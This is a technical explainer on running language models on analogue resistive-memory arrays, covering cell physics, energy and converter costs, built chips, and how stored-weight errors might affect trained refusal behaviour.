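# Running large neural networks on resistive memory, and what its errors mean for AI safety

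## How a resistive-memory array multiplies a matrix

Resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM) is computer memory whose cells store values as electrical resistance. A voltage pulse changes a cell's resistance, and the cell keeps it when the power goes off. A grid of these cells can also multiply a vector by a matrix. Voltages applied to its rows produce currents at its columns, and those currents give the product. Engineers call this analogue in-memory computing. Most of the computation in large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, is this operation, so hardware researchers keep trying to run them on resistive cells.

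An ordinary chip stores a network's numbers in one place and does the arithmetic in another, and moving the numbers can take more energy than the arithmetic. A resistive array can save energy by multiplying the numbers where they are stored, but its answers are never exact. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that the weights stored in an array deviate from the intended ones, so nobody can simply train a network once and copy it from one piece of hardware to another. The open questions are whether this hardware could run large models with little energy, and whether its errors would matter for the safety of those models.

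The safety behaviour that matters most here is refusal. After a language model has learnt to predict text, its developers train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers to decline requests for help with things like building weapons. Evaluators test this by giving the model harmful and harmless prompts and measuring the share of each that it declines. Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so refusal is stored on the array along with them.

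### Why a language model is mostly matrices

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. In a typical layer every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs,

y_j = Σ_i W_ij · x_i,

and computing all the outputs together means multiplying the vector x by the matrix W. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 5 and 2, one output is 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12.

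Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of near-identical blocks. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of in-memory hardware for language models, describes the matrices in a block. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. In a step called attention, the model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth weight matrix processes the mixture, and two larger ones make up the feed-forward part of the block.

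Those six matrices are the same for every user and every sentence, so they can be written into an array once and stay there. Attention also multiplies queries, keys and values, which depend on the text and so can't be written once and left in place. To avoid recomputing old keys and values for each new token, the software saves them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. *End-to-End Transformer Acceleration Through Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, whose cache can reach 3 terabytes, three times the size of the weights, when it handles 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once.

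How much of the work falls on the fixed matrices? Wolters and colleagues report two figures that sit badly together: more than 95% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, and only 65% for transformers at a length of 512 tokens, with the share falling as texts get longer. A rough count of multiplications helps here. Let d be the length of each token's vector and N the number of tokens in the text. In the standard design the four attention matrices have d × d entries each and the two feed-forward matrices 4 × d × d each, so one token costs 12d² multiplications with fixed weights. Comparing its query with N keys and mixing N values costs another 2Nd. The fixed share is then

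6d / (6d + N).

For GPT-3, with d = 12,288 and N = 2,048, that comes to 97%, in line with the higher figure. For BERT-base, with d = 768 and N = 512, it comes to 90%, so the 65% presumably comes from a narrower model or from a count that includes other operations.

The number of tokens, N, probably matters more than this disagreement. For a model with d = 4,096, the fixed matrices and attention require equal numbers of multiplications at about 24,600 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the fixed matrices account for a fifth of the multiplications, unless the model skips part of the attention, as some do. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* that the longest context windows grew from around 10,000 tokens in 2023 to over 10 million in 2026. An array that holds only fixed weights therefore does nearly all the multiplying for a short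 question but a much smaller share for a long document.

### A cell and its transistor

*Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* (Ielmini and Pedretti, 2025) describes the usual RRAM cell as a thin insulator between two metal electrodes. The insulator is often a metal oxide, such as the five-nanometre layer of hafnium dioxide in the circuit from *Neuromorphic object localization using resistive memories and ultrasonic transducers*.

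A fresh cell hardly conducts. An initial voltage treatment called forming breaks the insulator down in a controlled way and leaves a thin conducting filament between the electrodes. In oxide cells, the filament consists of sites where oxygen atoms are missing. Later pulses only have to open and close a gap in it. A pulse of one polarity, called a reset, drives the vacant sites away from part of the filament, which opens a gap and raises the resistance. A pulse of the opposite polarity, called a set, drives the sites back and lowers the resistance again.

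The cell can hold resistances between "on" and "off". A longer or stronger reset pulse opens a wider gap and leaves a higher resistance, and a cap on the current during a set pulse controls how low the resistance can go. Multiplication uses the inverse of resistance, conductance, which measures how easily the cell passes current and is expressed in siemens. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022) built and measured NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million RRAM cells, described in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*. Its conductances run from 1 to 40 microsiemens (µS), equivalent to resistances from a million ohms down to 25,000. Writing pulses on the chip start at 1.2 volts for a set and 1.5 volts for a reset. Reading uses a low voltage that leaves the filament in place.

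Most chips put an access transistor in series with each cell, as a switch that connects the cell to the array's wires or cuts it off. Without such a switch, a pulse meant for one cell would also drive current through its neighbours. The transistor also caps the current during a set pulse, which helps determine the cell's final value. But it has to be big enough to carry the programming current, and Ielmini and Pedretti note that this makes the whole cell much larger than the filament device alone requires.

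Many experiments on language models concern phase-change memory (PCM), a related technology in which the conductance depends on how crystalline a small piece of material is. An array does the same arithmetic with either type of memory.

### One multiplication, step by step

To compute the earlier sum, 5 × 2 + 2 × 1, we can let 10 µS stand for a weight of 1 and 0.1 V for an input of 1. Two cells in the same column store the weights 5 and 2 as conductances of 50 µS and 20 µS. The inputs 2 and 1 become 0.2 V on the first cell's row and 0.1 V on the second's. A circuit called a digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) produces these voltages from the digital inputs.

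Each cell follows Ohm's law, I = G × V, where G is the conductance and I the current. The first cell passes 50 µS × 0.2 V = 10 microamperes (µA) and the second passes 20 µS × 0.1 V = 2 µA. Both feed the same column wire, and currents that meet in a wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law), so the wire carries 10 + 2 = 12 µA. On this scale, one unit of weight times one unit of input produces 1 µA, so 12 µA represents a result of 12.

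At the end of the column, an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the current back into a number, using a limited set of levels. An ADC with sixteen levels, spaced 1 µA apart from 0 to 15 µA, would output 12 for any current between 11.5 and 12.5 µA, and 15 for any current above 15 µA. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes the same two effects at the input, where the DAC rounds activations and clips any outside its range.

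The advantage of an array is that all its columns do this at once. A second column on the same two rows, with cells of 10 and 40 µS, would deliver 2 + 4 = 6 µA at the same time from the same voltages. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns can in principle do 65,536 multiplications and the matching additions in a single step. In practice, many designs switch on only some of the rows at a time. The number of rows switched on together, called the row parallelism, determines how many currents, and how many small errors, go into each sum.

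Many real chips instead feed in the inputs one binary digit at a time. An input of 5, which is 101 in binary, takes three steps: row on, row off, row on. Digital circuits then weight the three results by 4, 2 and 1 and add them. This method needs only a simple switch instead of a DAC. It also avoids the problem that some cells do not follow Ohm's law very well. Each cell only ever receives one voltage, so its current does not have to be proportional to voltage.

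Instead of measuring the summed current, NeuRRAM leaves the column unconnected and reads the voltage the column settles at, which is the average of the row voltages weighted by the cells' conductances. For the two cells above, this is (50 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1) / (50 + 20), or about 0.171 V. Multiplying this by the column's total conductance of 70 µS, which is known beforehand, gives the 12 µA. Wan and colleagues chose voltage sensing because large summed currents need large transistors to absorb them, and because it lets the chip use all its rows in one cycle.

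### Negative weights, finer weights and bigger matrices

Roughly half the weights in a network are negative, but a conductance cannot be. One solution, used by NeuRRAM, is to store each weight in two cells and subtract one current from the other. For a positive weight, the first cell gets a conductance proportional to the weight and the second stays at the minimum. For a negative weight, the roles swap. The largest weight in the matrix gets the full 40 µS, so a negative weight half that size is stored as 1 µS in the first cell and 20 µS in the second. The difference is −19 µS rather than −20 µS because the minimum conductance is 1 µS, not zero. The chip applies opposite voltages to the two rows, so the currents subtract in the column they share. This roughly doubles the number of cells. A small image-recognition network with 274,461 parameters used 553,524 cells.

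The other common solution, described in *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021), is to add the same constant, or offset, to every weight so that all of them become positive, and remove its effect afterwards. Suppose the weights are 3 and −2 and the inputs are again 2 and 1, so the right answer is 4. With an offset of 4, the stored weights are 7 and 2, and the column yields 7 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 16. The correction is the offset times the sum of the inputs, 4 × 3 = 12, and subtracting it leaves 4. This method needs one cell per weight, but every output now depends on getting a fairly large correction right.

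In both schemes, the largest weight in an array sets the scale for the whole array. Karfakis and Gupta point out that a few unusually large weights squeeze all the others into a small part of the conductance range, where a given cell error is larger relative to the weight.

Some cells can hold only a few levels reliably, so designers may spread one weight over several cells, a method called bit slicing. Xiao and colleagues use 6-bit weights as an example. A single cell would need 64 levels to hold any such weight, but two cells with eight levels each can hold 58 as a 7 and a 2, because 58 = 8 × 7 + 2. The two cells sit in separate columns, and each column's output is converted to digital separately. Digital circuits then multiply the first result by 8 and add the second. With an input of 2, the columns give 14 and 4, and 8 × 14 + 4 = 116, which is 58 × 2. Each additional slice requires another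 conversion. Xiao and colleagues doubt that bit slicing is usually worth the extra conversions, because in their simulations of an image classifier, storing each weight whole in analogue form (with a pair of cells for the sign) was nearly as robust to cell errors.

A large matrix has to be split across many arrays. A matrix from a language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, while each NeuRRAM array has 256 of each. With two rows per weight, one array covers 128 inputs and 256 outputs, so the matrix needs 32 × 16 = 512 arrays. Splitting the outputs is harmless because the arrays compute different parts of the answer, but splitting the inputs adds rounding. Each output becomes a sum over 32 arrays, and in the usual design an ADC converts each array's partial sum separately before digital circuits add them up. Each output then includes 32 roundings, where a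 big enough array would have needed one.

### Why attention usually stays digital

All of this assumes that the matrix stays fixed. Wolters and colleagues estimate that writing an RRAM cell takes about 100 nanoseconds and 2 nanojoules, while writing a cell of SRAM, the ordinary fast memory on a processor, takes less than a nanosecond and less than a tenth of a nanojoule. They estimate that an RRAM cell lasts about 100,000 writes, and an SRAM cell more than 10^16. These limits matter little for weights, which are written once, but they are a problem for keys and values, which change with every text.

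Mia, Duan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Trilinear Compute-in-Memory Architecture for Energy-Efficient Transformer Acceleration* that BERT-base needs about 75.5 million cell writes for one pass over 512 tokens. That count covers 12 blocks of 12 attention heads, with each number spread over four 2-bit cells and doubled for the sign. Their cells are ferroelectric transistors rather than RRAM, but the count would be the same for any 2-bit cell. If each RRAM cell were written once per pass, the endurance that Wolters and colleagues give would allow 100,000 passes, which is under three hours at ten passes a second. Spare cells and better devices would extend that lifetime, but it is far below what a practical device needs.

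Designers have tried several ways to avoid rewriting cells when computing attention. Yang and colleagues compute the product of queries and keys, Q·Kᵀ, as (Q·W_Kᵀ)·Xᵀ, where W_K is a fixed weight matrix and X holds the token vectors. The keys then never need to be written into the cells, but X still does. Mia and colleagues object that such rearrangements reduce the writes without eliminating them. They propose feeding in the changing numbers as a voltage on a second gate of each transistor, so that nothing needs rewriting. They evaluated this design in simulation, and an ordinary two-terminal RRAM cell has no such gate.

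Feng and colleagues argue that newer RRAM and phase-change cells make the required writing practical, and they put most of the KV cache into analogue arrays. To limit the effect of noise, they keep digital copies only for the first 8 tokens and the most recent 120 or so. The first tokens matter because models direct a lot of attention to them, so an error there affects every later token. They tested the method in a simulation with noise fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips, and scored it by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Average perplexity over nine language models was 11.06 without noise, 33.91 with the whole cache exposed to noise, and 11.95 with the selected tokens protected.

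The more common approach is to compute attention digitally. Karfakis and Gupta use digital circuits for the attention products and for each model's input and output layers, as does *MXFormer* (2026), which stores its fixed weights in charge-trap transistors, another kind of analogue memory. Attention is still not exact, because analogue arrays produce the queries, keys and values, and any errors from those arrays carry into the digital calculation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to their protected tokens.

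## Where the energy goes and how large a model fits

### Fetching a weight, or using it in place

Keeping the weights in an array saves the energy of fetching them. Karfakis and Gupta cite estimates that Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre circuits. By those estimates, multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a running total takes about 0.23 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 160 to 320 pJ for each 8-bit weight, so fetching a weight takes around a thousand times as much energy as the arithmetic.

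Newer memory stacked next to the processor uses several times less energy per bit, but arithmetic also uses less energy than it did. In 2024, Wolters and colleagues still put the energy used to move data orders of magnitude above the energy used for arithmetic. They also cite findings that powerful processors can spend more than 60% of their time waiting for data.

We can work out how much energy a whole machine uses per weight from a recent comparison. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMAL*, simulated an accelerator that keeps a language model's weights in RRAM arrays, and compared it with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Running Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the H100 produced 0.4 tokens per joule, or 2.5 joules per token. Each token uses each weight about once, so the H100 used about 190 pJ per weight. The simulated accelerator produced 9.85 tokens per joule,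 or about 8 pJ per weight.

The cells should use far less than that. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that reading every weight of a 7-billion-weight model would take about 0.3 millijoules (mJ) per token, not counting conversion to digital. With two cells per weight, that is 0.04 pJ per weight, several thousand times less than the H100 uses. The estimate assumes cells with around 256 distinguishable levels, which is optimistic.

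This comparison tests the GPU under its worst conditions, though. Chong and colleagues ran it at a batch size of one, so it processed one text at a time and had to fetch all 13 billion weights for each token. A busy server processes many texts together and uses each fetched weight for all of them. Suppose that fetching took 150 of the 190 pJ and that the server handled 32 texts at once. Fetching would then take about 5 pJ per use, the total would fall to about 45 pJ, and the advantage would shrink from 25-fold to about sixfold. An analogue array gains nothing from this kind of batching, because every new input needs its own pass through the cells and converters. Karfakis and Gupta therefore stress small batches, which are typical of phones, cars and services that must answer fast. Models on noisy arrays also tend to write longer answers, which can cancel the energy saved on each token.

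### What a conversion costs

If reading the cells takes 0.04 pJ per weight and a whole simulated accelerator takes 8 pJ, nearly all the energy is used elsewhere in the accelerator. The ADC at the end of each column may well use much of it.

If a column has 256 cells, each with 16 levels (0 to 15), and receives its inputs one binary digit at a time, the sum can be any whole number from 0 to 3,840. Reading it exactly requires a 12-bit ADC, which has 4,096 levels. An 8-bit ADC has only 256 levels, so each level covers about 15 neighbouring sums.

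The 12-bit ADC would use much more energy because each extra bit of resolution requires less thermal noise. One common type of ADC works by successive approximation. It compares the signal with the middle of its range, then with the middle of whichever half the signal is in, and so on, making one comparison per bit. An extra bit adds only one comparison, but it also halves the step that the circuit has to resolve, so the circuit's own thermal noise voltage has to halve too. Thermal noise power is inversely proportional to the capacitance that holds the signal, so halving the noise voltage takes four times the capacitance and about four times the energy to charge it.

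At low precision, thermal noise is not the main limit, and a common rule of thumb is that each added bit doubles the energy of a conversion. Somewhere around 10 bits, the growth approaches fourfold per bit. Going from 8 bits to an exact 12 would then take at least 16 times as much energy per conversion, and perhaps far more. Another type, the flash ADC, makes all its comparisons at once, so the number of comparators roughly doubles with each bit, from 63 for 6 bits to 255 for 8.

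We can compare the energy used by the cells and the ADCs in the 7-billion-weight model. If each weight takes two rows, as in NeuRRAM, a 256-row column holds 128 weights, and the model fills about 55 million columns. With 8-bit inputs fed in one bit at a time, each token needs eight readings of every column, or about 440 million conversions. If we assume, for illustration, that an 8-bit conversion uses 2 pJ and that this energy doubles with each added bit, the conversions take 0.9 mJ per token, three times as much as the cells. At 6 bits they would take 0.2 mJ, and at 10 bits 3.5 mJ. Switching on fewer rows at a time would raise all these figures, because fewer multiplications would share each conversion, but it would also reduce the error in each sum.

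In 2016 Ali Shafiee and colleagues designed ISAAC, an accelerator built around resistive arrays, and estimated that ADCs took 58% of each tile's power and 31% of its area. Chong and colleagues' RRAM blocks cover 65% of the area of each processing unit but draw only 10% of its power, and they attribute the large area partly to DACs and ADCs. An ADC can therefore take up a lot of area even where it uses little power.

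Designers simplify ADCs in ways that cause errors. They use 4 to 8 bits where an exact sum would need more, which increases clipping and rounding. They also make all the columns of an array share one ADC range. A separate range for each column would fit its outputs better, but Karfakis and Gupta point out that the extra reference circuits would take about as much area as the ADC itself. Noise and distortion inside the ADC reduce its precision further, so an ADC sold as 8-bit may distinguish fewer than 256 levels. Karfakis and Gupta therefore count only effective bits, the resolution that remains after these losses.

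### The part that arrays do not speed up

The cells and ADCs together would use a little over 1 mJ per token in the 7-billion-weight example. Chong and colleagues' simulated accelerator uses about 43 mJ per token on an 8-billion-weight model. The gap is too large to be explained by the different models and assumptions behind the two figures, so most of the energy goes to work that the RRAM arrays do not do.

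The arithmetic for this is Amdahl's law. If the fixed matrices take a share f of the original energy and become g times cheaper, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/g)

times cheaper. If f is 80% and g is 40, the new energy is 0.2 + 0.8/40 = 0.22 of the old, a gain of about 4.5. Improving the arrays from 40 times cheaper to 140 times raises the gain only to 4.9, and free arrays would bring it to 5. Making the other 20% five times cheaper, with the arrays left at 40, brings it to nearly 17. Past a certain point, work on the arrays matters much less than work on everything around them.

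The fixed share shrinks as texts get longer, so the gain shrinks too. The table uses the previous section's count of multiplications for a model whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers, and assumes that every multiplication originally used the same energy.

| Tokens in the text | Share of work in fixed matrices | Overall gain if they become 40 times cheaper | Overall gain if they become 140 times cheaper |
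|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 98% | 22 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 92% | 10 | 12 |
| 24,576 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The real figures for long texts could be worse. A server can spread the energy used to fetch weights over many users, but each user has a separate KV cache, so attention's share of the energy is probably larger than its share of the multiplications.

Digital hardware can also reduce the energy that attention uses. *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a circuit that computes attention scores inside ordinary fast memory, at up to 34.1 trillion operations per joule. That figure excludes the energy used to fetch data from off the chip, which may be the larger part of the total when the KV cache is long.

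Chong and colleagues' processing unit uses most of its power outside the RRAM array. Each unit also has a block of digital SRAM for an adapter, a set of extra weights that adjusts the model to a particular task. The adapter is tiny compared with the model, but the SRAM block uses 78% of the unit's power, while the RRAM array and its converters use 10%.

### Projected gains

The best-known projection comes from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues. According to Karfakis and Gupta, it projects that arrays of non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, for models that fit. At 140 times, the whole system, including attention and data traffic, would have to run on less than 1% of the GPU's energy. The projection can hold only if the digital parts become far more efficient along with the matrix operations. The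 A100 dates from 2020, and later GPUs do more work per joule, so the gain over them would be smaller.

IBM researchers cite a larger projection, of up to three orders of magnitude, for mixture-of-experts models on three-dimensional memory. These models split much of their feed-forward part into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so most of the weights are idle for any given token. Because idle weights use almost no energy on non-volatile cells, the design suits this kind of memory well if all the experts fit.

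PRIMAL's 25-fold gain over the H100 also comes from a simulation. Chong and colleagues designed the digital circuits in detail, modelled the other parts in software and then simulated the whole system. No one has yet shown a gain this large on a built chip running a large language model.

### What built chips achieve

Chip makers quote efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so 1 TOPS/W means 1 pJ per operation, and 20 TOPS/W means 0.05 pJ.

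In July 2026 the memory maker SK hynix, the Californian start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California presented a chip that adds currents in RRAM. A standard array on the chip has 256 8-bit ADCs, according to *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026). The chip's efficiency fell by nearly half, from 21.3 to 11.9 TOPS/W, when its clock speed was raised from 100 to 400 megahertz.

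The network was tested on Visual Wake Words, a simple benchmark in which it decides whether a photograph contains a person. It was 80.36% accurate, according to *SK하이닉스, HBM 이후 '메모리 연산' 기술 검증* (박, 2026), a Korean news report that names the journal as *Advanced Intelligent Systems*. Guessing would score about 50%. The same network in 4-bit software did about as well, which suggests that the analogue errors did little harm here. But Shilov puts the network at about 36,000 weights, and a 70-billion-weight model is about two million times larger.

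Other recent chips use RRAM without adding currents. *PROTEUS* (Zheng, Massah Bavani and colleagues) describes a chip that stores weights in RRAM, streams them into SRAM on the same chip and multiplies with digital logic. Its measured efficiency was 6.4 TOPS/W, and it ran five kinds of network, including BERT-Tiny, a miniature language model. *CENTAUR*, also digital, combines RRAM with eDRAM, a compact on-chip memory, and runs a small image model called Tiny-ViT with 1.75% lower accuracy than in software.

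Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) took a larger step towards language models with a chip they presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference. It stacks RRAM on a logic chip and generates 14 to 136 tokens per second. This stacking suggests that the RRAM stores weights for digital circuits, though it does not rule out analogue sums.

This difference matters a good deal for safety. A digital design reads each cell separately and rounds the result to 0 or 1, so it avoids the small errors that accumulate in an analogue sum. Its errors are occasional flipped bits, and evidence about noisy analogue arrays is of little use for understanding them.

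| Chip | How it multiplies | Process | Reported efficiency | Energy per operation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, TetraMem and USC | adds currents in RRAM | 65 nm | 21.3 TOPS/W | 0.047 pJ | measured |
| PROTEUS | digital logic beside RRAM | 40 nm | 6.4 TOPS/W | 0.16 pJ | measured |
| *CENTAUR* | digital, RRAM with eDRAM | 40 nm | 38.5 TFLOPS/W | 0.026 pJ | measured |
| TetraMem MLX300 | adds currents in RRAM | 12 nm | 50 to 80 TOPS/W | 0.013 to 0.02 pJ | design target |
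| TSMC test chip | digital, inside memory | 2 nm | up to 234.4 TOPS/W | 0.004 pJ | measured, one circuit block |
| Nvidia H100 | digital GPU | 4 nm class | about 2.8 TOPS/W | 0.35 pJ | specification, whole board |

The TSMC row comes from the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a chip conference, and the H100 row uses Nvidia's published peak of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 700 watts.

The figures in the efficiency column aren't directly comparable because they cover different amounts of hardware and use different precisions. The H100 figure covers a complete board with its memory, while the TSMC figure covers one block that needs a chip built around it. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers using 4-bit pieces takes four multiplications, so the same chip's figure is four times higher when counted in 4-bit operations than in 8-bit operations. If TetraMem's target for the MLX300 refers to 4-bit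 operations, it corresponds to roughly 12 to 20 TOPS/W at 8 bits.

TOPS/W is a loose measure of efficiency, as the figures for earlier RRAM chips show. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) lists one analogue chip at 78.4 TOPS/W, another at 66.5, and a 2023 processor at 51.4 to 251. That fivefold range probably reflects different precisions and operating modes. Zheng and colleagues seem right to complain that the efficiency of a circuit block, or even a system, often fails to carry over to real applications.

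Still, the table weakens one common argument for analogue computing. Digital arithmetic inside memory already uses only 0.004 pJ per operation on the newest process, and it needs no ADCs. Digital circuits also gain more than ADCs do from each new generation of smaller transistors. But SRAM lacks capacity. The stronger argument for RRAM is that it can pack many weights onto a chip and keep them there without power, which is true whether the chip adds currents or computes digitally.

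### What is on sale

TetraMem has gone furthest towards selling analogue RRAM chips. In May 2026 it announced that it had manufactured its 22-nanometre MLX200 and completed the first tests, with evaluation kits due in the second half of the year. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reported in October that the company had sent the finished design of the MLX300 to the factory. TetraMem aims the MLX300 at audio, vision and small language models.

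Weebit Nano, an RRAM company, showed an in-memory computing board in November. Turudic (2026), in *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*, describes it as a platform for AI researchers that comes with sample code. The analogue product closest to use in ordinary computers is EnCharge's EN100, a card that plugs into a laptop's storage slot and computes with charge on capacitors instead of RRAM. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, gives its target performance as 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS/W.

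### How many chips a large model needs

An MLX300 will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights. A 70-billion-weight model would need about 1,100 of them, and a trillion-weight model would need more than 15,000. A single H100 can hold the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits in less than half of its 80 gigabytes of memory.

With a single user, most of these chips would also be idle at any moment, because a token passes through the model's blocks one after another. A 70-billion-weight model typically has 80 blocks, each filling about 14 chips, so about 14 chips would be working while the other thousand or more were idle. In a simulation, Chong and colleagues save up to 80% of the system's power by switching off the RRAM arrays of idle layers. This works because RRAM keeps its weights without power, whereas SRAM would lose them. Serving many users at once could keep more of the chips busy, but GPUs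 also become efficient in that setting.

Each tile in Chong and colleagues' design holds 1,024 arrays of 256 × 256 cells, about 67 million cells in total, and takes up 227.5 square millimetres of silicon. With one cell per weight, 70 billion weights would need over 1,000 tiles, which would fill more than three standard 300-millimetre wafers. Using two cells per weight would double both numbers. Smaller cells alone would not help much, because ADCs, wiring and digital logic take up much of the area.

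Stacking cells in layers is a more promising solution. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) reports an analogue block, built from the layered flash memory used in solid-state drives, that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 70 billion weights would take about 14,600 square millimetres, a fifth of a wafer, not counting the digital circuits a complete chip needs. Flash has different errors from RRAM, but this density shows why the most ambitious projections assume three-dimensional memory.

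So far, measured results for analogue RRAM come from networks millions of times smaller than a frontier language model. Almost everything known about large models on such arrays comes from simulation.

### What rewriting costs

Loading a model into RRAM takes a lot of energy per cell but little in total. Wolters and colleagues estimate 2 nanojoules per write, so writing the 14 billion cells of a 7-billion-weight model once takes 28 joules, about what Chong and colleagues' accelerator uses for 650 tokens. Real programming takes repeated pulses and checks, but even ten times the energy would hardly matter for a model that then runs for months.

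The KV cache is different because every token needs new writes. A typical 7-billion-weight model has 32 blocks, and in the standard design each token adds a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each to every block, or 262,144 numbers in all. If each number takes eight cells, as in the earlier BERT example, that makes 2.1 million writes and about 4 mJ per token. Multiplying by all seven billion weights would take 0.3 mJ in the cells, so storing one token's keys and values in RRAM would use about 14 times as much energy as reading the whole model.

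Wear is the other problem. A cache with room for 4,096 tokens, filled continuously at 50 tokens per second and overwritten when full, rewrites each cell every 82 seconds. At that rate, a cell would reach Wolters and colleagues' limit of 100,000 writes after about 95 days. That is much longer than the few hours in the BERT example, and more durable cells would last longer, but few operators would accept a server part that wears out in about three months. Chong and colleagues keep the KV cache in SRAM, in a circular buffer that spreads the load evenly, and keep that memory powered even when the layer is idle.

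RRAM is even less suited to training. Each step of ordinary training changes nearly every weight, and a large run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so the cells could wear out before training finished. Each change is also tiny, often far smaller than the error from a single write. Most designs therefore train the model on GPUs and write the finished weights into RRAM once.

Adapters can change the model afterwards. Chong and colleagues leave the original weights untouched in RRAM and put the adapter in SRAM, where they can swap it for each new task. A developer who found that a deployed model had started to answer harmful requests could in principle correct it by swapping the adapter, without rewriting any RRAM cells. This requires the SRAM block, which draws 78% of the unit's power. The billions of weights in RRAM must also stay close to their original values for as long as the model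 is in use.

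## Errors in the stored weights

No cell gets exactly the conductance its weight requires, and its conductance changes afterwards. Anyone testing a model on an array needs to know whether these errors will persist. An error that repeats at every reading produces a slightly different model, which a tester can examine like any other, but the next chip will hold a different one. An error that grows over days or years makes old test results unreliable. An error that is new at every reading can make one chip give two different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling switched off.

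*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) divides weight noise into static and dynamic, and counts both read noise and drift as dynamic. Testers need to distinguish these two, because an hour of tests would reveal read noise but hardly any drift.

| Error | Same at the next reading? | Same a month later? | Same on another chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | yes | yes, though drift adds to it | no |
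| Stuck cell | yes | yes, though wear can add more | no |
| Current not proportional to voltage | yes | yes | roughly |
| Relaxation | yes, once the first seconds have passed | mostly | no |
| Retention loss | yes | no | similar on average, different cell by cell |
| Temperature | yes | only at the same temperature | only at the same temperature |
| Read noise | no | no | no |

### Errors that stay fixed after writing

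Chips write a cell by trial and error, a method called write-and-verify. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021), an early account of the NeuRRAM chip, describes how that chip does it. The chip reads the cell and, if the conductance is too low, applies a weak set pulse to raise it. It then reads the cell again and repeats the pulse with 0.1 volts more each time, until the conductance is within 1 µS of the target. If the conductance goes too high, the chip lowers it with reset pulses, and it stops trying after 30 switches between set and reset. A cell needs 8.5 pulses on average.

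The programming error is the gap that remains between a cell's target conductance and its actual conductance after programming. Accepting a narrower range of values around the target reduces this error but takes more pulses. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports this tradeoff for an array of 32 hafnium-oxide cells with conductances from 10 to 90 µS. Accepting any value within 2% of the target took about 11 pulses per cell and kept the standard deviation of the error below 1 µS. Accepting only values within 0.2% took about 89 pulses and kept it below 0.1 µS.

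*Harnessing the Full Potential of RRAMs through Scalable and Distributed In-Memory Computing* (Vo, Chowdhury et al., 2025) simulated a 66 × 66 matrix multiplication on cells of four RRAM materials, all with write-and-verify. The result's relative error was 2% for the best material and 23%, 49% and 60% for the others. The matrix came from a public collection of test matrices, not a neural network, so the ranking of the materials is probably more informative than the percentages.

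A stuck cell causes a much larger error, but this happens less often. Suppose a weight near zero is meant to be stored as two cells at NeuRRAM's minimum of 1 µS, and one of them is stuck at 40 µS. The array then computes with the largest weight it can represent. A cell stuck at the minimum does less harm, because about half of all cells in this scheme should be at the minimum anyway.

Stuck cells that matter make up at most about 1% of the NeuRRAM chip, or 30,000 of its 3 million cells, because the other 99% reached the target window in time. Some of that 1% may only have been slow or unable to reach a high conductance. All 32 of Falcone and colleagues' cells formed properly, but a sample that small could easily contain no failures even if several per cent of cells made by the same process fail.

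Simulations often assume much higher fault rates. In the worst case simulated in *XBTorch* (2026), a simulation framework, 20% of the cells are stuck and the test network's accuracy falls below 40%. Storing several copies of each matrix and averaging their currents brings accuracy back above 80%, within 5% of the fault-free result, but uses several times as many cells. Moving important weights away from faulty cells needs less extra hardware, but requires a map of each chip's faults.

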